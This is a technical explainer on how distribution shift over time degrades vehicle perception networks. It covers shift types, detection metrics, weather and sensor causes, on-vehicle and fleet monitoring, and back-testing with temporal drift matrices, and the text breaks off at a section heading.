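# Distribution shift over time in vehicle perception, and how to detect that a deployed network has degraded

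## What distribution shift over time is, and how it differs from lost performance

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in service. In a vehicle, the model is usually a perception network, which is a neural network that turns camera images, or the returns of a radar or a lidar (a laser scanner), into a list of the objects around the car. The network stays fixed after training, while seasons change, new kinds of vehicle appear and lenses get scratched. Over months and years, the training data resembles the current input less and less. This shift may or may not make the network worse at its task. A fall in performance is called degradation, whatever the cause.

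Distribution shift is easy to confuse with lost performance because shift is much easier to observe. Comparing new images with old ones requires only the images, but checking whether the network still detects pedestrians as well as it did also requires someone or something to establish where the pedestrians were.

### From recordings to a frozen network

Development starts with recordings from test vehicles. Annotators label each pedestrian, cyclist and car by drawing a box around it and assigning it a class. Engineers divide the labelled recordings into training, validation and test sets. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (its internal parameters, usually many millions) to reduce the average loss, a number that grows with the gap between the network's output and the labels. Engineers use the validation set to choose between candidate networks and the test set to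 measure performance at release.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how a network enters service in safety-critical work. Independent testers verify the network, and their results go into a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe. The network goes into service only after the safety case is approved, with a plan for monitoring and updating it. Its weights then stay fixed until the next update.

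The test figure is an average over a sample, and it carries over to the road only if new inputs come independently from the same distribution as the training data (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021, *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*). This condition can fail before deployment. For example, nearly identical frames from one drive can end up in both the training and the test set, which biases the result (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch, 2024, *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*). New hardware also breaks the condition. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), recordings from a fleet with an earlier generation of sensors help in modelling traffic scenarios but are insufficient for predicting the safety performance of a system with the latest sensors.

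### What the performance figures measure

A detector outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence between 0 and 1, and the software discards boxes below a chosen confidence threshold. An evaluator then matches the remaining boxes to the labelled ones, typically accepting a match when the area the two boxes share is at least half of the area they cover together. Matched boxes are true positives (TP), boxes with no real object behind them are false positives (FP), and real objects without a box are false negatives (FN). Two ratios follow:

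- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real objects that the network detects
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of detections that are real objects

Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, so a recall figure is hard to interpret without its threshold. Average precision avoids dependence on a single threshold by measuring the area under the precision-recall curve for one class as the threshold varies. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these values over all classes, and some benchmarks also average over stricter and looser matching rules. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) puts the leading mAP on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, at around 63%, and notes that such scores rest on test images assumed to share the training distribution. mAP is convenient for comparing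 detectors, but it can hide a decline in one class when used to monitor a deployed detector. With ten classes, a fall of 0.03 in the average precision for pedestrians alone lowers mAP by 0.003.

A network is well calibrated if a share *c* of its detections with confidence *c* is correct, so that eight in ten detections at 0.8 are real. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts *N* detections into bins by confidence, finds the gap between the share correct and the mean confidence in each bin *b*, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of detections n_b in each bin: Σ (n_b / N) × |correct_b − confidence_b|. Deep networks are typically poorly calibrated to begin with, and as Abrecht and colleagues point out, their calibration worsens on data from outside the training distribution. This makes the confidences less reliable under a shift,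 when an engineer would most like to use them.

Now take an invented pedestrian detector whose recall was 0.95 at release and has since fallen to 0.92. Out of 1,000 pedestrians it used to miss 50 and now misses 80, which is 60% more misses. The headline figure is a weighted average over slices, subsets of the data defined by a condition:

recall = Σ (share of pedestrians in slice × recall in slice)

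Suppose that at release 90% of pedestrians appeared by day, with a recall of 0.96, and 10% at night, with a recall of 0.86, for an overall recall of 0.95. If the fleet's owners then drive more at night, so that 40% of pedestrians appear in the dark, overall recall drops to 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.86 = 0.92, although the network performs as well as before both by day and by night. Overall recall would also drop to 0.92 if the mix stayed the same and recall at night fell to 0.56. An engineer who sees only the overall figure cannot tell whether driving habits have changed or the detector now misses nearly half of all pedestrians at night.

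### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians sort shifts by which part of the data's probability distribution changes. Write X for the input, say one camera image, and Y for its correct labels. The joint distribution splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Fog is the standard driving example. Foggy images become more common, but the correct labels for any given foggy image stay the same. *Shift Happens* (2021) explains that this can hurt a network, even though the relation it learned still holds, because the classifier is not optimal for every input. If the training set holds few foggy images, large errors on them add little to the average loss, so training leaves those errors in place. When fog becomes frequent, the same errors add much more to the average loss.

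In label shift P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. There are more cyclists in summer, but each cyclist looks like the cyclists in the recordings. The effect on the metrics is lopsided. Recall for cyclists counts only real cyclists, so it stays where it was. Precision rises, because the same number of false detections now sits among more true ones, and in winter it falls back. (This holds only roughly for a detector: more cyclists also means more cyclists partly hidden behind one another, and then P(X|Y) has changed as well.)

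Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), while P(X) may stay the same. If a road authority gives an existing sign a new meaning, the images don't change but the correct answer does. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks this as the hardest kind of shift for any trained model, because the learning procedure cannot account for the change. It is also the hardest to notice. According to *Explanation Shift* (2023), concept shift can be recognised only if new data arrive with new labels. Rerunning last year's test set will not reveal it, because the labels are also from last year and the score will be the same.

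Real shifts are seldom of a single type. In summer there are more cyclists, but the light is also stronger and people wear different clothes. Podkopaev and Ramdas call the assumption of a pure covariate or label shift unverifiable and often unrealistic. Terminology also varies between papers. Hodge and colleagues use "semantic shift" to cover both label and concept shift, whereas Ferreira and colleagues use it for familiar classes with unfamiliar attributes, such as pedestrians in winter coats when the detector was trained on summer data.

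### Distributional shift as a safety concern

To connect these formulas with accidents, Abrecht and colleagues list fourteen "safety concerns" about deep networks in automated driving. They sort the concerns into four groups: the open world, the preparation of data, the characteristics of the networks, and their analysis and evaluation. "Distributional shift over time" belongs to the open-world group. It was already one of nine concerns in an earlier list from 2020, and the revision kept it unchanged. A separate entry, "domain mismatch", covers differences caused by how engineers capture and process data, for instance training on synthetic images or on images from another camera. Some detection methods work for both, but the manufacturer can't control how the world changes. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar list to a driverless regional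 train and also places data drift among the concerns that arise after deployment.

The Bosch engineers follow the cause-and-effect model of ISO 21448, a standard that covers hazards arising without any fault in the system and requires monitoring in the field. In this model, a safety concern is the source of a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness inside the network. When a triggering condition activates the weakness, the network produces a wrong output, which may lead to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. In one of their examples, the training data contained nothing like a new road sign that orders drivers to stop, so the network fails to recognise the sign and the car may drive on. If the network instead mistakes it for another sign that orders a stop, the output is wrong but no hazard follows.

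The same holds for the 30 additional misses per 1,000 in the pedestrian example. Some are people far away on the pavement or people the detector finds in the next frame, but others may be people stepping off the kerb. Recall counts every miss equally, so Abrecht and colleagues want evaluations that weight errors by their relevance to driving.

They also distinguish two distributions that can shift. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as road types, weather and hours. The ODD distribution describes, in terms that people use, how often each condition and each type of road user occurs. The sensor data distribution describes how often each pattern of pixels or lidar points occurs, and it differs for every sensor. The sensor data distribution depends on the ODD distribution, so the arrival of electric scooters changes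 both, while an ageing camera changes only the sensor data distribution. Safety engineers write requirements about the ODD, which nobody can specify down to the pixel, whereas a monitor in the car works with pixels and lidar points.

The training data may therefore not cover every situation inside the ODD. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. Unlike a Chinese sign, a rare European sign lies inside the detector's ODD, but the network may never have learned it from the few training images that showed it.

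### Three questions that need separate answers

Someone checking a deployed network may want to know whether the incoming data as a whole have changed since release, whether one particular input is unusual, or whether performance has fallen. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

| Situation | Have the incoming data changed? | Is this input unusual? | Has performance fallen? |
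|---|---|---|---|
| The fleet drives more at dusk, which the training set covered well | Yes | No | No |
| One pedestrian wears a carnival costume, and the network detects her | No | Yes | No |
| An existing road sign gets a new meaning | No | No | Yes |

The sign is a special case because a frozen network gives the same outputs for the same inputs. If the mix of inputs has not changed, the network's performance can fall only because the correct answers have changed.

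An unusual input, which researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD), does not reliably indicate a wrong output. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Its accuracy was 0.937 on the original images, 0.804 when their brightness was doubled, 0.552 when it was tripled and 0.379 when it was quadrupled. There is no obvious brightness at which an image becomes "unusual". A monitor that rejected every image with doubled brightness would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one, and it would still accept the 6% of original images that the classifier gets wrong. The paper proposes judging monitors by whether they catch wrong outputs. The classifier is small by current standards, but the argument is about definitions and does not depend on the classifier's size.

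A change in the data as a whole is not a much better guide to lost performance. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) gives the example of speckles on a camera lens, which alter the images but may harm the network's performance only by changing very specific areas of the image. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises shift-based monitors for raising false alarms over harmless shifts. Engineers still use measures of shift because labels for recent data come late or never, even though, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), these measures correlate only weakly with actual performance loss.

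Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore divide shifts into benign and harmful ones. With R for the risk, meaning the average loss, a shift is harmful if

R(now) > R(at release) + ε

where ε is a tolerance fixed in advance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the same form for a running average. For the pedestrian detector the natural risk is the share of missed pedestrians, which has gone from 0.05 to 0.08. With a tolerance of 0.02 the shift is harmful, and with 0.05 it is benign. Statistics cannot supply the tolerance. It has to come from the safety case, preferably before anybody has seen the new figure.

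### The on-vehicle monitor and the fleet monitor

These questions also call for different monitors. An on-vehicle monitor must react within seconds, so it deals mainly with the current input and output. Ferreira and colleagues describe its job as detecting unsafe predictions and triggering a corrective action, which might be slowing down or switching to a backup sensor. Some monitors cover more than perception. The robotaxi company Zoox has introduced a "robot monitor" which, according to *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026), is meant to keep an overall assessment of the vehicle's health across hardware and software. A fleet monitor works on data pooled from many vehicles over days or months. It is too slow to prevent any particular collision, but it informs decisions about the network, such as whether to investigate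 or retrain it.

The fleet monitor is better placed than a single car to detect the fall in recall from 0.95 to 0.92. A car that passes 100 pedestrians should miss about 5 at the old recall and 8 at the new one, but even at the old recall, chance alone would produce 8 or more misses roughly one time in eight. Over 10,000 pedestrians, the expected misses are 500 and 800, and the standard deviation around the 500 is only about 22 if misses are independent. The real variation is larger, because one badly lit crossing can cause several misses. A fault in one car, however, has to be detected in that car, because it barely changes the fleet average. If one camera in a fleet of 1,000 equally used cars fails so badly that recall in that car drops from 0.95 to 0.50, the pooled recall falls by only 0.00045.

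## Listing what can change: weather, roads, road users and sensors

An engineer who sees recall fall from 0.95 to 0.92 needs a list of possible causes, preferably one drawn up before release. For each cause, it helps to know how the sensor data change, for how long, and whether the change reverses, because this determines which monitors can detect it. Fog passes within hours, so it hardly affects a monthly fleet average. A scratch on a lens is permanent but affects only one car. The size of the loss matters too, but published measurements are much scarcer for ageing sensors and changing roads than for weather and darkness.

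### Weather, light and season

Fog scatters light and adds a grey veil to the camera image. The share of light that reaches the camera directly from an object at distance *d* is exp(−β*d*), where β describes the density of the fog. With β = 0.02 per metre, 82% of the light from a pedestrian 10 m away gets through, but only 37% from one 50 m away. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so about 14% of it survives at 50 m. Droplets close to the car can also produce false echoes.

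Rain puts streaks in the air, drops on the glass and reflections on the road. Falling snow hides parts of objects, while snow on the ground covers road markings and changes the background behind pedestrians. These conditions last from minutes to weeks, and their effects then disappear, except for the dirt left on the sensors.

When a car drives towards a low sun, the sun saturates part of the image, and light scattered inside the lens lowers the contrast elsewhere. The glare can end at the next bend, but in winter it can recur all day. At 52° north, roughly the latitude of Berlin, the midday sun in late December is only about 15° above the horizon.

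The seasons combine these effects and add bare trees, heavier clothing and early darkness. Darkness alone could explain the example, because enough extra night driving lowers overall recall to 0.92 with no change in the network, as calculated earlier. The evening rush hour is light in June and dark in December, which adds to night driving in winter. The effect reverses in spring, so comparisons across years should use the same months.

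### SHIFT: conditions that worsen in steps

Measuring the effect of one condition requires images in which only that condition changes, and these are hard to collect on public roads. *SHIFT*, by Sun, Segu and colleagues, uses the driving simulator CARLA instead. The dataset has 4,850 drives with 2.5 million annotated frames. In 4,250 of the drives, conditions stay fixed for 50 seconds. In the other 600, they change gradually, for example from day to night or from clear to foggy, and then change back. These 600 drives last between 20 seconds and 33 minutes, so the same change happens at different speeds.

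In its appendix, *SHIFT* (2022) defines time of day by the sun's altitude, from directly overhead to 5° below the horizon. Rain has three levels, with precipitation at 20, 50 and 100 on the simulator's scale. Cloud and standing water increase with it, and the heaviest level also has more fog, so even in a simulator, rain changes several conditions at once.

Sun and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN, a detector design from 2015, on clear daytime images only and tested it in the other conditions:

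| Test condition | mAP (%) | Change from clear day |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 46.9 | |
| Partly cloudy | 47.4 | +1% |
| Overcast | 41.1 | −12% |
| Rain | 41.3 | −12% |
| Dawn or dusk | 37.3 | −20% |
| Fog | 21.0 | −55% |
| Night | 15.4 | −67% |

The loss grows unevenly with the shift. There was no loss under partial cloud, but a 12% loss under full cloud, 20% at dusk and more than three times that at night. The table doesn't show how the loss grows from light to heavy rain, because the researchers merged the finer steps to match the weather labels of BDD100K, a large collection of real driving videos.

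Most of the detection errors were missed objects, because the shift lowered the confidence of correct detections below the preset threshold. Recall therefore falls most, and an engineer who counts only false detections may notice little of the degradation.

The ranking of conditions also depends on the task. A network that assigns a class to every pixel did worse in rain (a score of 54.6) than in fog (62.4), compared with 83.6 on a clear day. In rain it labelled a quarter of the sky as building. Two networks in the same car can therefore need different entries in the inventory.

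Sun and colleagues found similar trends, and the same ranking of methods, on the simulated SHIFT dataset and on real recordings from BDD100K. For one pixel-labelling network, the largest loss was 49% on SHIFT and 57% on BDD100K, but only 11% on VIPER, an older dataset made from a video game. A simulator can therefore badly understate a loss, so an engineer should check it against some real recordings before relying on it.

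### Artificial corruptions of real images

A cheaper method is to take real photographs and spoil them. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied 15 corruptions, grouped as noise, blur, digital artefacts and weather, at five levels of severity each. They averaged the detector's score P over all corruptions *c* and severities *s*:

mean performance under corruption = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P(c, s)

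On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, this average was 12.2 for Faster R-CNN, compared with 36.4 on the clean images. The detector kept a third of its performance, compared with half on COCO, a set of everyday photographs. Michaelis and colleagues point to the many small objects in street scenes, which suggests that detection of distant pedestrians would suffer.

They also tested the detector on a version of Cityscapes with realistic synthetic fog. It kept 83% of its score at β = 0.005 per metre, 69% at 0.01 and 51% at 0.02. Visibility, defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, is roughly 3/β, so it is still about 150 m in the densest of these fogs. Real fog can be much thicker. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes recordings from northern Europe with visibility between 20 and 100 m.

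How much a corruption changed the pixels was a poor guide to how much performance the detector lost. Corruptions that altered the pixels more tended to do slightly less harm (the correlation between pixel change and retained performance was 0.45). Fog and extra brightness alter the whole image but leave local structure intact, whereas impulse noise ruins a few scattered pixels and hurts the detector badly. A monitor that ranks causes by how much they change the pixels would often rank them wrongly.

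The detectors of 2019 are now outdated, but the method has spread to other sensors. KITTI-C, a later benchmark, has 27 corruptions for cameras and lidar, including strong sunlight. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) trains add-on modules that clean up corrupted sensor data for a frozen detector. It shows three example scenes from KITTI-C in which the detector without them found 1 of 15 cars in snow, 5 of 19 in rain and 4 of 10 in fog. Over the full test, repairing the camera data alone restored 20 points of average precision in snow for one detector, which gives a rough idea of how much the corruption had lowered it.

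*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) introduced RoboBEV, which tests 33 networks that merge several sensors into a map seen from above. Its tests include hardware failures such as a dead camera, lost frames and a failed lidar. The numbered severity levels in such tests can be unevenly spaced. *RESBev* (2026) simulates darkness by multiplying the brightness by 0.85, 0.325 and 0.3, so its second and third levels are almost the same. On a graph of performance loss against severity level, the curve would appear to flatten because the darkness hardly changes between those two levels.

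### Real bad weather

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, a collection of real scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table compares the detectors' relative losses in average precision for pedestrians with the relative losses for all classes in the older tests.

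| Condition | SHIFT (simulated, all classes) | Tests of 2019 (all classes) | ACDC, 2026 (pedestrians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 55% | 17–49% (synthetic) | 9–13% |
| Rain | 12% | 1% | 21–27% |
| Snow | not included | 15% | 1–11% |
| Night | 67% | 28% | 35–49% |

The columns differ partly because the same word covers different conditions. Michaelis and colleagues took their rain, snow and night images from BDD100K, and they note that images labelled "rainy" often show only a wet road. The fog figures depend on how dense the fog is. All the columns show a heavy loss at night, and night was the worst condition in both SHIFT and the ACDC test. An engineer can use the table to decide which slices to examine first, but should not copy a percentage from it into a safety case.

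Some of the loss reported on ACDC may have nothing to do with weather, because ACDC comes from different places and a different camera than BDD100K, although Mahin and colleagues say that their design isolates the effect of the environment. Some samples are also tiny. The reported loss of 73–91% for trucks at night is based on 22 trucks. The fog images contain 238 pedestrians, enough to measure a recall near 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.03, which is also the size of the drop in the running example.

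Their Faster R-CNN found 59% of pedestrians on clear days, 48% in rain and 39% at night. These recall values are far below the invented 0.95, as one would expect on a benchmark with many small and half-hidden people. Newer designs did not obviously help, since YOLO11m and the older YOLOv8m both kept 75% of their clear-weather scores over the four conditions.

Good calibration is weak evidence that a detector still finds everyone, because calibration error covers only the boxes the detector outputs, not the pedestrians it misses. At night YOLO11m lost 54% of its mAP, yet its expected calibration error fell from 0.021 to 0.014. In the SHIFT experiments, where the network had to classify every pixel, calibration error rose from 3% on a clear day to 65% at night.

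The number of pedestrians a degraded detector misses depends partly on its confidence threshold. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, kept a YOLOv8x detector frozen and set the threshold on clear days so that it would miss at most 20% of objects. With that threshold, the detector missed 28–36% at night. Lower thresholds brought the misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. The work is at an early stage, and the detector was trained on everyday photographs rather than driving scenes, so the exact numbers may not carry over. Still, that many false detections would make the detector useless for driving, and adjusting the threshold cannot restore the network's ability to separate objects from the background.

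### Repaving, markings and work zones

Roads change abruptly. A repaved street has darker asphalt, and for a while it may have no markings, or temporary ones next to the remains of the old ones. The new surface then stays for years. For a pedestrian detector, this mostly changes the background, and detection is most likely to worsen for people in dark clothes on fresh asphalt. A network that detects lanes or signs is far more vulnerable to road changes.

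Work zones last from hours to months, and the road usually returns to its earlier state. They add cones, barriers and machines. Diverted pedestrians walk on the carriageway, and workers kneel or stand half hidden behind equipment. Training data recorded on ordinary streets may contain few people in these positions.

In June 2026 Waymo recalled part of its robotaxi fleet over how the cars handled freeway work zones. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that the cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into closed sections. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) also says the software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* reports that the recall covered 3,871 vehicles and followed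 at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco.

According to these news accounts, the cause was recognition, but we can't tell from them whether a network missed the signs or later software misinterpreted them. Nor can we tell whether anything had shifted since training, as the cars may never have handled such closures well. The case does show how small the relevant slice can be. Thirteen incidents in a fleet of nearly 3,900 cars would not noticeably change an average over all signs, so work zones have to be listed as a separate slice before anyone can measure performance on them.

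### New kinds of road user

Electric scooters are the standard example of a road user that appeared after the training data was collected. Abrecht and colleagues note that nobody foresaw them, that many detection datasets lack them, and that a detector would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. The mistake is understandable because the rider stands upright and the scooter covers only a few pixels. Cargo bikes and delivery robots on the pavement are other examples. Such changes take years and do not reverse. Fashion also changes how pedestrians look, but more slowly.

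The labelling guide determines whether the mistake appears in the figures. Suppose a detector marks every scooter rider as a pedestrian. If the annotators also label riders as pedestrians, the boxes count as correct, and recall and precision both look fine. If the guide has a separate class for riders, the same boxes count as false positives, so pedestrian precision falls while pedestrian recall stays at 0.95. A monitor of pedestrian recall would not raise an alarm in either case.

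Classifying a scooter rider as a pedestrian does harm when other software uses the class to predict where the rider will be. A person walking at 5 km/h covers 2.8 m in two seconds, whereas a scooter at 20 km/h covers 11 m. A planner that assumes walking speed may predict that the rider is still at the kerb when the scooter is already in the car's lane. Comparing the class with the measured speed would reveal the problem without labels, because very few pedestrians keep up 20 km/h for long.

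### Dirt, ageing and replaced parts

Unlike the causes above, changes in the sensors usually start in one car. Abrecht and colleagues list ageing sensors among the sources of shift over time but give no measured losses. Optics and geometry at least show what kind of loss to expect.

Mud on a lens or on the glass in front of it is too close to be in focus, so it appears as a soft patch that hides or blurs part of the image. It can appear within a second and stay until someone cleans it off. Software can tell it apart from fog because the patch stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves. Scratches and clouding of the optics build up over years and are permanent. They scatter light, so they do the most harm at night against oncoming headlights, where detection is already weakest.

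Different faults can cause similar patterns of performance loss. *CrowdCC* (2026) compares how different corruptions affect a range of models for crowd counting, a related task. The models ranked almost identically under lens flare and haze, with a correlation of 0.94. But haze is in the air between the camera and the scene, while flare arises inside the optics, so the remedies differ. An engineer may therefore be able to infer from the errors that contrast is low, but not whether to wait for better weather or replace a lens. Comparing the car with others on the same road can distinguish the two causes, since haze affects them all.

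Dirt on a lidar's cover weakens the pulse on the way out and again on the way back. If the dirt lets 80% of the light through on each pass, 64% of the usual signal returns. For a surface that fills the beam, the returned signal falls with the square of the distance, so the maximum detection range shrinks to √0.64 = 0.8 of its former value. A pedestrian whom the lidar could previously detect from 100 m away is now detectable only within 80 m.

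Sensor calibration records where each sensor is mounted and which way it points. Vibration, temperature and minor knocks can move a sensor over months, and a windscreen replacement can move a front camera in an afternoon, because many are mounted behind the glass. For a camera 1.5 m above a flat road, the feet of a pedestrian 40 m away appear 2.1° below the horizon. If the camera has tilted by half a degree and the calibration has not been updated, the calculated distance becomes 32 m or 52 m, depending on the direction of the tilt. A half-degree error to the side shifts the pedestrian's calculated position by 35 cm, enough for many of the lidar points on her body to fall outside the bounding box drawn from the camera image.

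When the sensors lose calibration, the detector may still draw an accurate box around a person in the image, so recall stays at 0.95 while the car misjudges where she is. For this cause, the inventory should include a different measure, such as position error. Recalibrating the sensors corrects the fault.

A later model year may have a new camera, and a software update can change how an existing camera sharpens images, removes noise or balances colours. Stronger noise removal, for example, can make night images more pleasant for people but also smooth away the faint outline of a distant pedestrian. The resulting domain mismatch looks like any other sudden shift in the fleet data. However, it begins on a known date or with a known version number, so it should be the easiest of the causes listed here to trace, provided the manufacturer stores the version with every recording.

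### An inventory for the pedestrian detector

The size of a slice limits how much of the fall it can explain. If a slice contains a share *w* of all pedestrians, its recall must drop by 0.03/*w* to lower overall recall by 0.03. A new camera fitted to 30% of the fleet would need to lower recall in those cars by 0.10. If only 1% of pedestrians appear in fog, fog cannot explain the fall, because even missing every one of them would lower overall recall by less than 0.01. A cause ruled out this way can still be dangerous for the people in its slice. The calculation only helps the engineer locate the source of the 0.03 drop, and it assumes that the mix of slices has stayed the same.

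| Cause | Period and reversal | Affected slice | Signal that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Minutes to days; reverses | Distant pedestrians | Contrast falls with distance, in all cars nearby |
| Rain and spray | Minutes to days; reverses | Pedestrians in rain, above all at night | Wiper use; misses rise and fall with it |
| Snow | Hours to weeks; reverses | Pedestrians half hidden by falling snow or against a white background | Temperature and weather reports; lidar echoes from empty air |
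| Low sun | Seconds to hours; recurs daily, more often in winter | Pedestrians in the direction of the sun | Saturated pixels where the sun should be, given time and heading |
| Longer nights | Months; reverses each year | Pedestrians at night | Larger share of night driving, with steady recall within each slice |
| Repaving, new markings | Sudden; lasts years | Dark clothing on fresh asphalt | Change at one place, in every car that passes |
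| Work zones | Hours to months; usually reverses | Workers, and pedestrians on the carriageway | Cones and barriers; lanes that differ from the map |
| Electric scooters | Years; does not reverse | Standing riders | "Pedestrians" moving at 20 km/h |
| Dirt on the lens | Seconds to weeks; until cleaned | One region of one camera's image | Soft patch that stays in place while the scene moves |
| Ageing optics | Years; until replaced | Pedestrians at night near headlights | Slow loss of sharpness, greater in older cars |
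| Windscreen replacement | Sudden; until recalibrated | All pedestrians seen by one car, mainly their positions | Jump on the date of the repair |
| Drifting sensor calibration | Months; until recalibrated | Distant pedestrians, in position more than recall | Lidar points beside the camera's boxes |
| Lidar signal loss | Seconds to years; dirt reverses, ageing does not | Distant pedestrians, if the detector uses lidar | Weaker echoes from familiar surfaces in dry weather |
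| New camera or image processing | Sudden; lasts until the next change | All pedestrians in cars with the new version | Difference between versions on the same roads in the same week |

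## Measuring how fast performance falls, using dated recordings

A team with several years of dated recordings can estimate, before release, how quickly a detector's performance will fall. It trains the detector on the recordings up to some past date, freezes it, and tests it on later recordings, as if the detector had been in service during those years. This method, called a back-test, requires labels for the later recordings, and the annotators must follow the same labelling guide throughout, because a change in the guide would look like degradation.

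### The temporal drift matrix

A back-test with a single split date gives a single figure, which may owe a lot to the choice of date. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, repeat the test for a series of dates and collect the results in a temporal drift matrix. They divide the timeline into periods and, for each period *i*, train a model f_i on all data up to the end of that period. They then test every model on every period *j*:

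M_ij = performance of f_i on data from period *j*

For periods the model has trained on, they test it only on the 30% of the data they set aside beforehand. For later periods they test it on all the data, since it has seen none of it. A team working with video should set aside whole drives rather than single frames. Otherwise near-identical frames can end up in both the training and test data, a leak that Abrecht and colleagues warn about. This would raise the scores for the training period and make the later fall look steeper than it is.

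Here is an invented matrix for the recall of the pedestrian detector:

| Trained on data through | Tested on 2023 | Tested on 2024 | Tested on 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 2024 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 2025 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The frozen detector in the top row finds 95% of the pedestrians in the 2023 test recordings, 94% in 2024 and 92% in 2025, the same fall as in the running example. The detector in the middle row was also trained on 2024 recordings. It still finds 95% in 2023, so training on newer recordings did not make it worse on the older ones. It also finds 95% in 2024, and 93% in 2025, its first year of simulated service. The detector in the bottom row was trained on all three years and finds 95%, 95% and 94%.

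The bottom right cell shows that even a detector trained on recordings from 2025 finds only 94% of that year's pedestrians, perhaps because it rained more. Retraining would therefore recover only about 2 of the 3 percentage points that the oldest detector lost across the top row. Part of that gain may also come from the amount of data, because each detector trains on everything up to its cut-off, so the later ones have more. The team can check this by training all three on equal amounts.

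Holzinger and Colletti summarise a matrix by its decay, the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of the cells to its right. In the example this is 0.947 − 0.930 = 0.017. This is smaller than the two-year loss because two of the three cells to the right of the diagonal cover a gap of only one year. Averaging the cells separately for each gap between training and testing is more useful for planning, and gives 0.947 with no gap, 0.935 after one year and 0.92 after two.

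The detector that the team is about to release is in the bottom row, which has no cells for future years. The team has to use the older rows to estimate how fast the detector's performance will fall, assuming that conditions will change about as much in the coming years as they did in past ones.

### One Manhattan intersection in 2019/2020 and 2023

The closest published example for pedestrians comes from a camera on a building. Turkcan, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *Constellation Dataset*, collected 13,314 labelled images of a street intersection in Manhattan, some from 2019 and 2020 and the rest from 2023. They trained one YOLOv8x detector on each period and tested both detectors on both periods, which amounts to a drift matrix with two rows and two columns. Unlike Holzinger and Colletti, they trained the newer detector on the newer data only. The scores are average precision in per cent:

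| Trained on | Tested on | Pedestrians | Vehicles | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019/2020 | 2019/2020 | 74.4 | 99.0 | 86.7 |
| 2019/2020 | 2023 | 77.8 | 93.5 | 85.6 |
| 2023 | 2019/2020 | 59.7 | 97.2 | 78.5 |
| 2023 | 2023 | 88.1 | 97.5 | 92.8 |

Turkcan and colleagues conclude that changes in the street made the models drift, and that operators should collect new data and refine their detectors regularly. They cite the newer detector's score of 92.8 on the newer images, against 85.6 for the older one. However, the older detector's mAP fell by only 1.1 points in about three years, and its score for pedestrians rose by 3.4. The 2023 pedestrians may have been easier to detect, which could hide some degradation in the detector, but the table gives no direct evidence that pedestrian detection got worse.

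The newer detector's advantage could also come from having more varied training data, regardless of the data's age. The older frames come from short clips at 10 frames a second, while the newer ones are 20 seconds apart. The 6,160 older training frames therefore span about 10 minutes in total, and the 4,070 newer ones span almost 23 hours. The same people appear in frame after frame of a 45-second clip, so the older detector learned from far fewer individuals.

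On the older images, the newer detector trails by 14.7 points for pedestrians, so variety of people cannot be the whole explanation. Something else differs between the two sets of recordings, possibly the street. But the newer training frames come from only four scenes, compared with fifteen older clips, so the newer detector may not have been trained on some of the lighting conditions in the older test. A fairer comparison would use the same frame spacing and a similar number of days from each period.

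The city also repaved the intersection in the meantime. Turkcan and colleagues note that five of the six test subsets from 2023 still show the old surface. The repaving therefore probably explains little of the difference, unless the sixth subset is much larger than the others. Another 600 test images show a day of wildfire smoke, a condition absent from both training sets.

Even a clean result would be hard to apply to a car. The camera always looks at the same junction from above, and the software converts its images to a view from directly overhead, in which a pedestrian covers very few pixels. A detector can come to rely on that one background, which it could not do in a moving car because the background keeps changing. Because the study covers only two periods, it also cannot show whether performance falls gradually or suddenly.

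### How large the losses are in other fields

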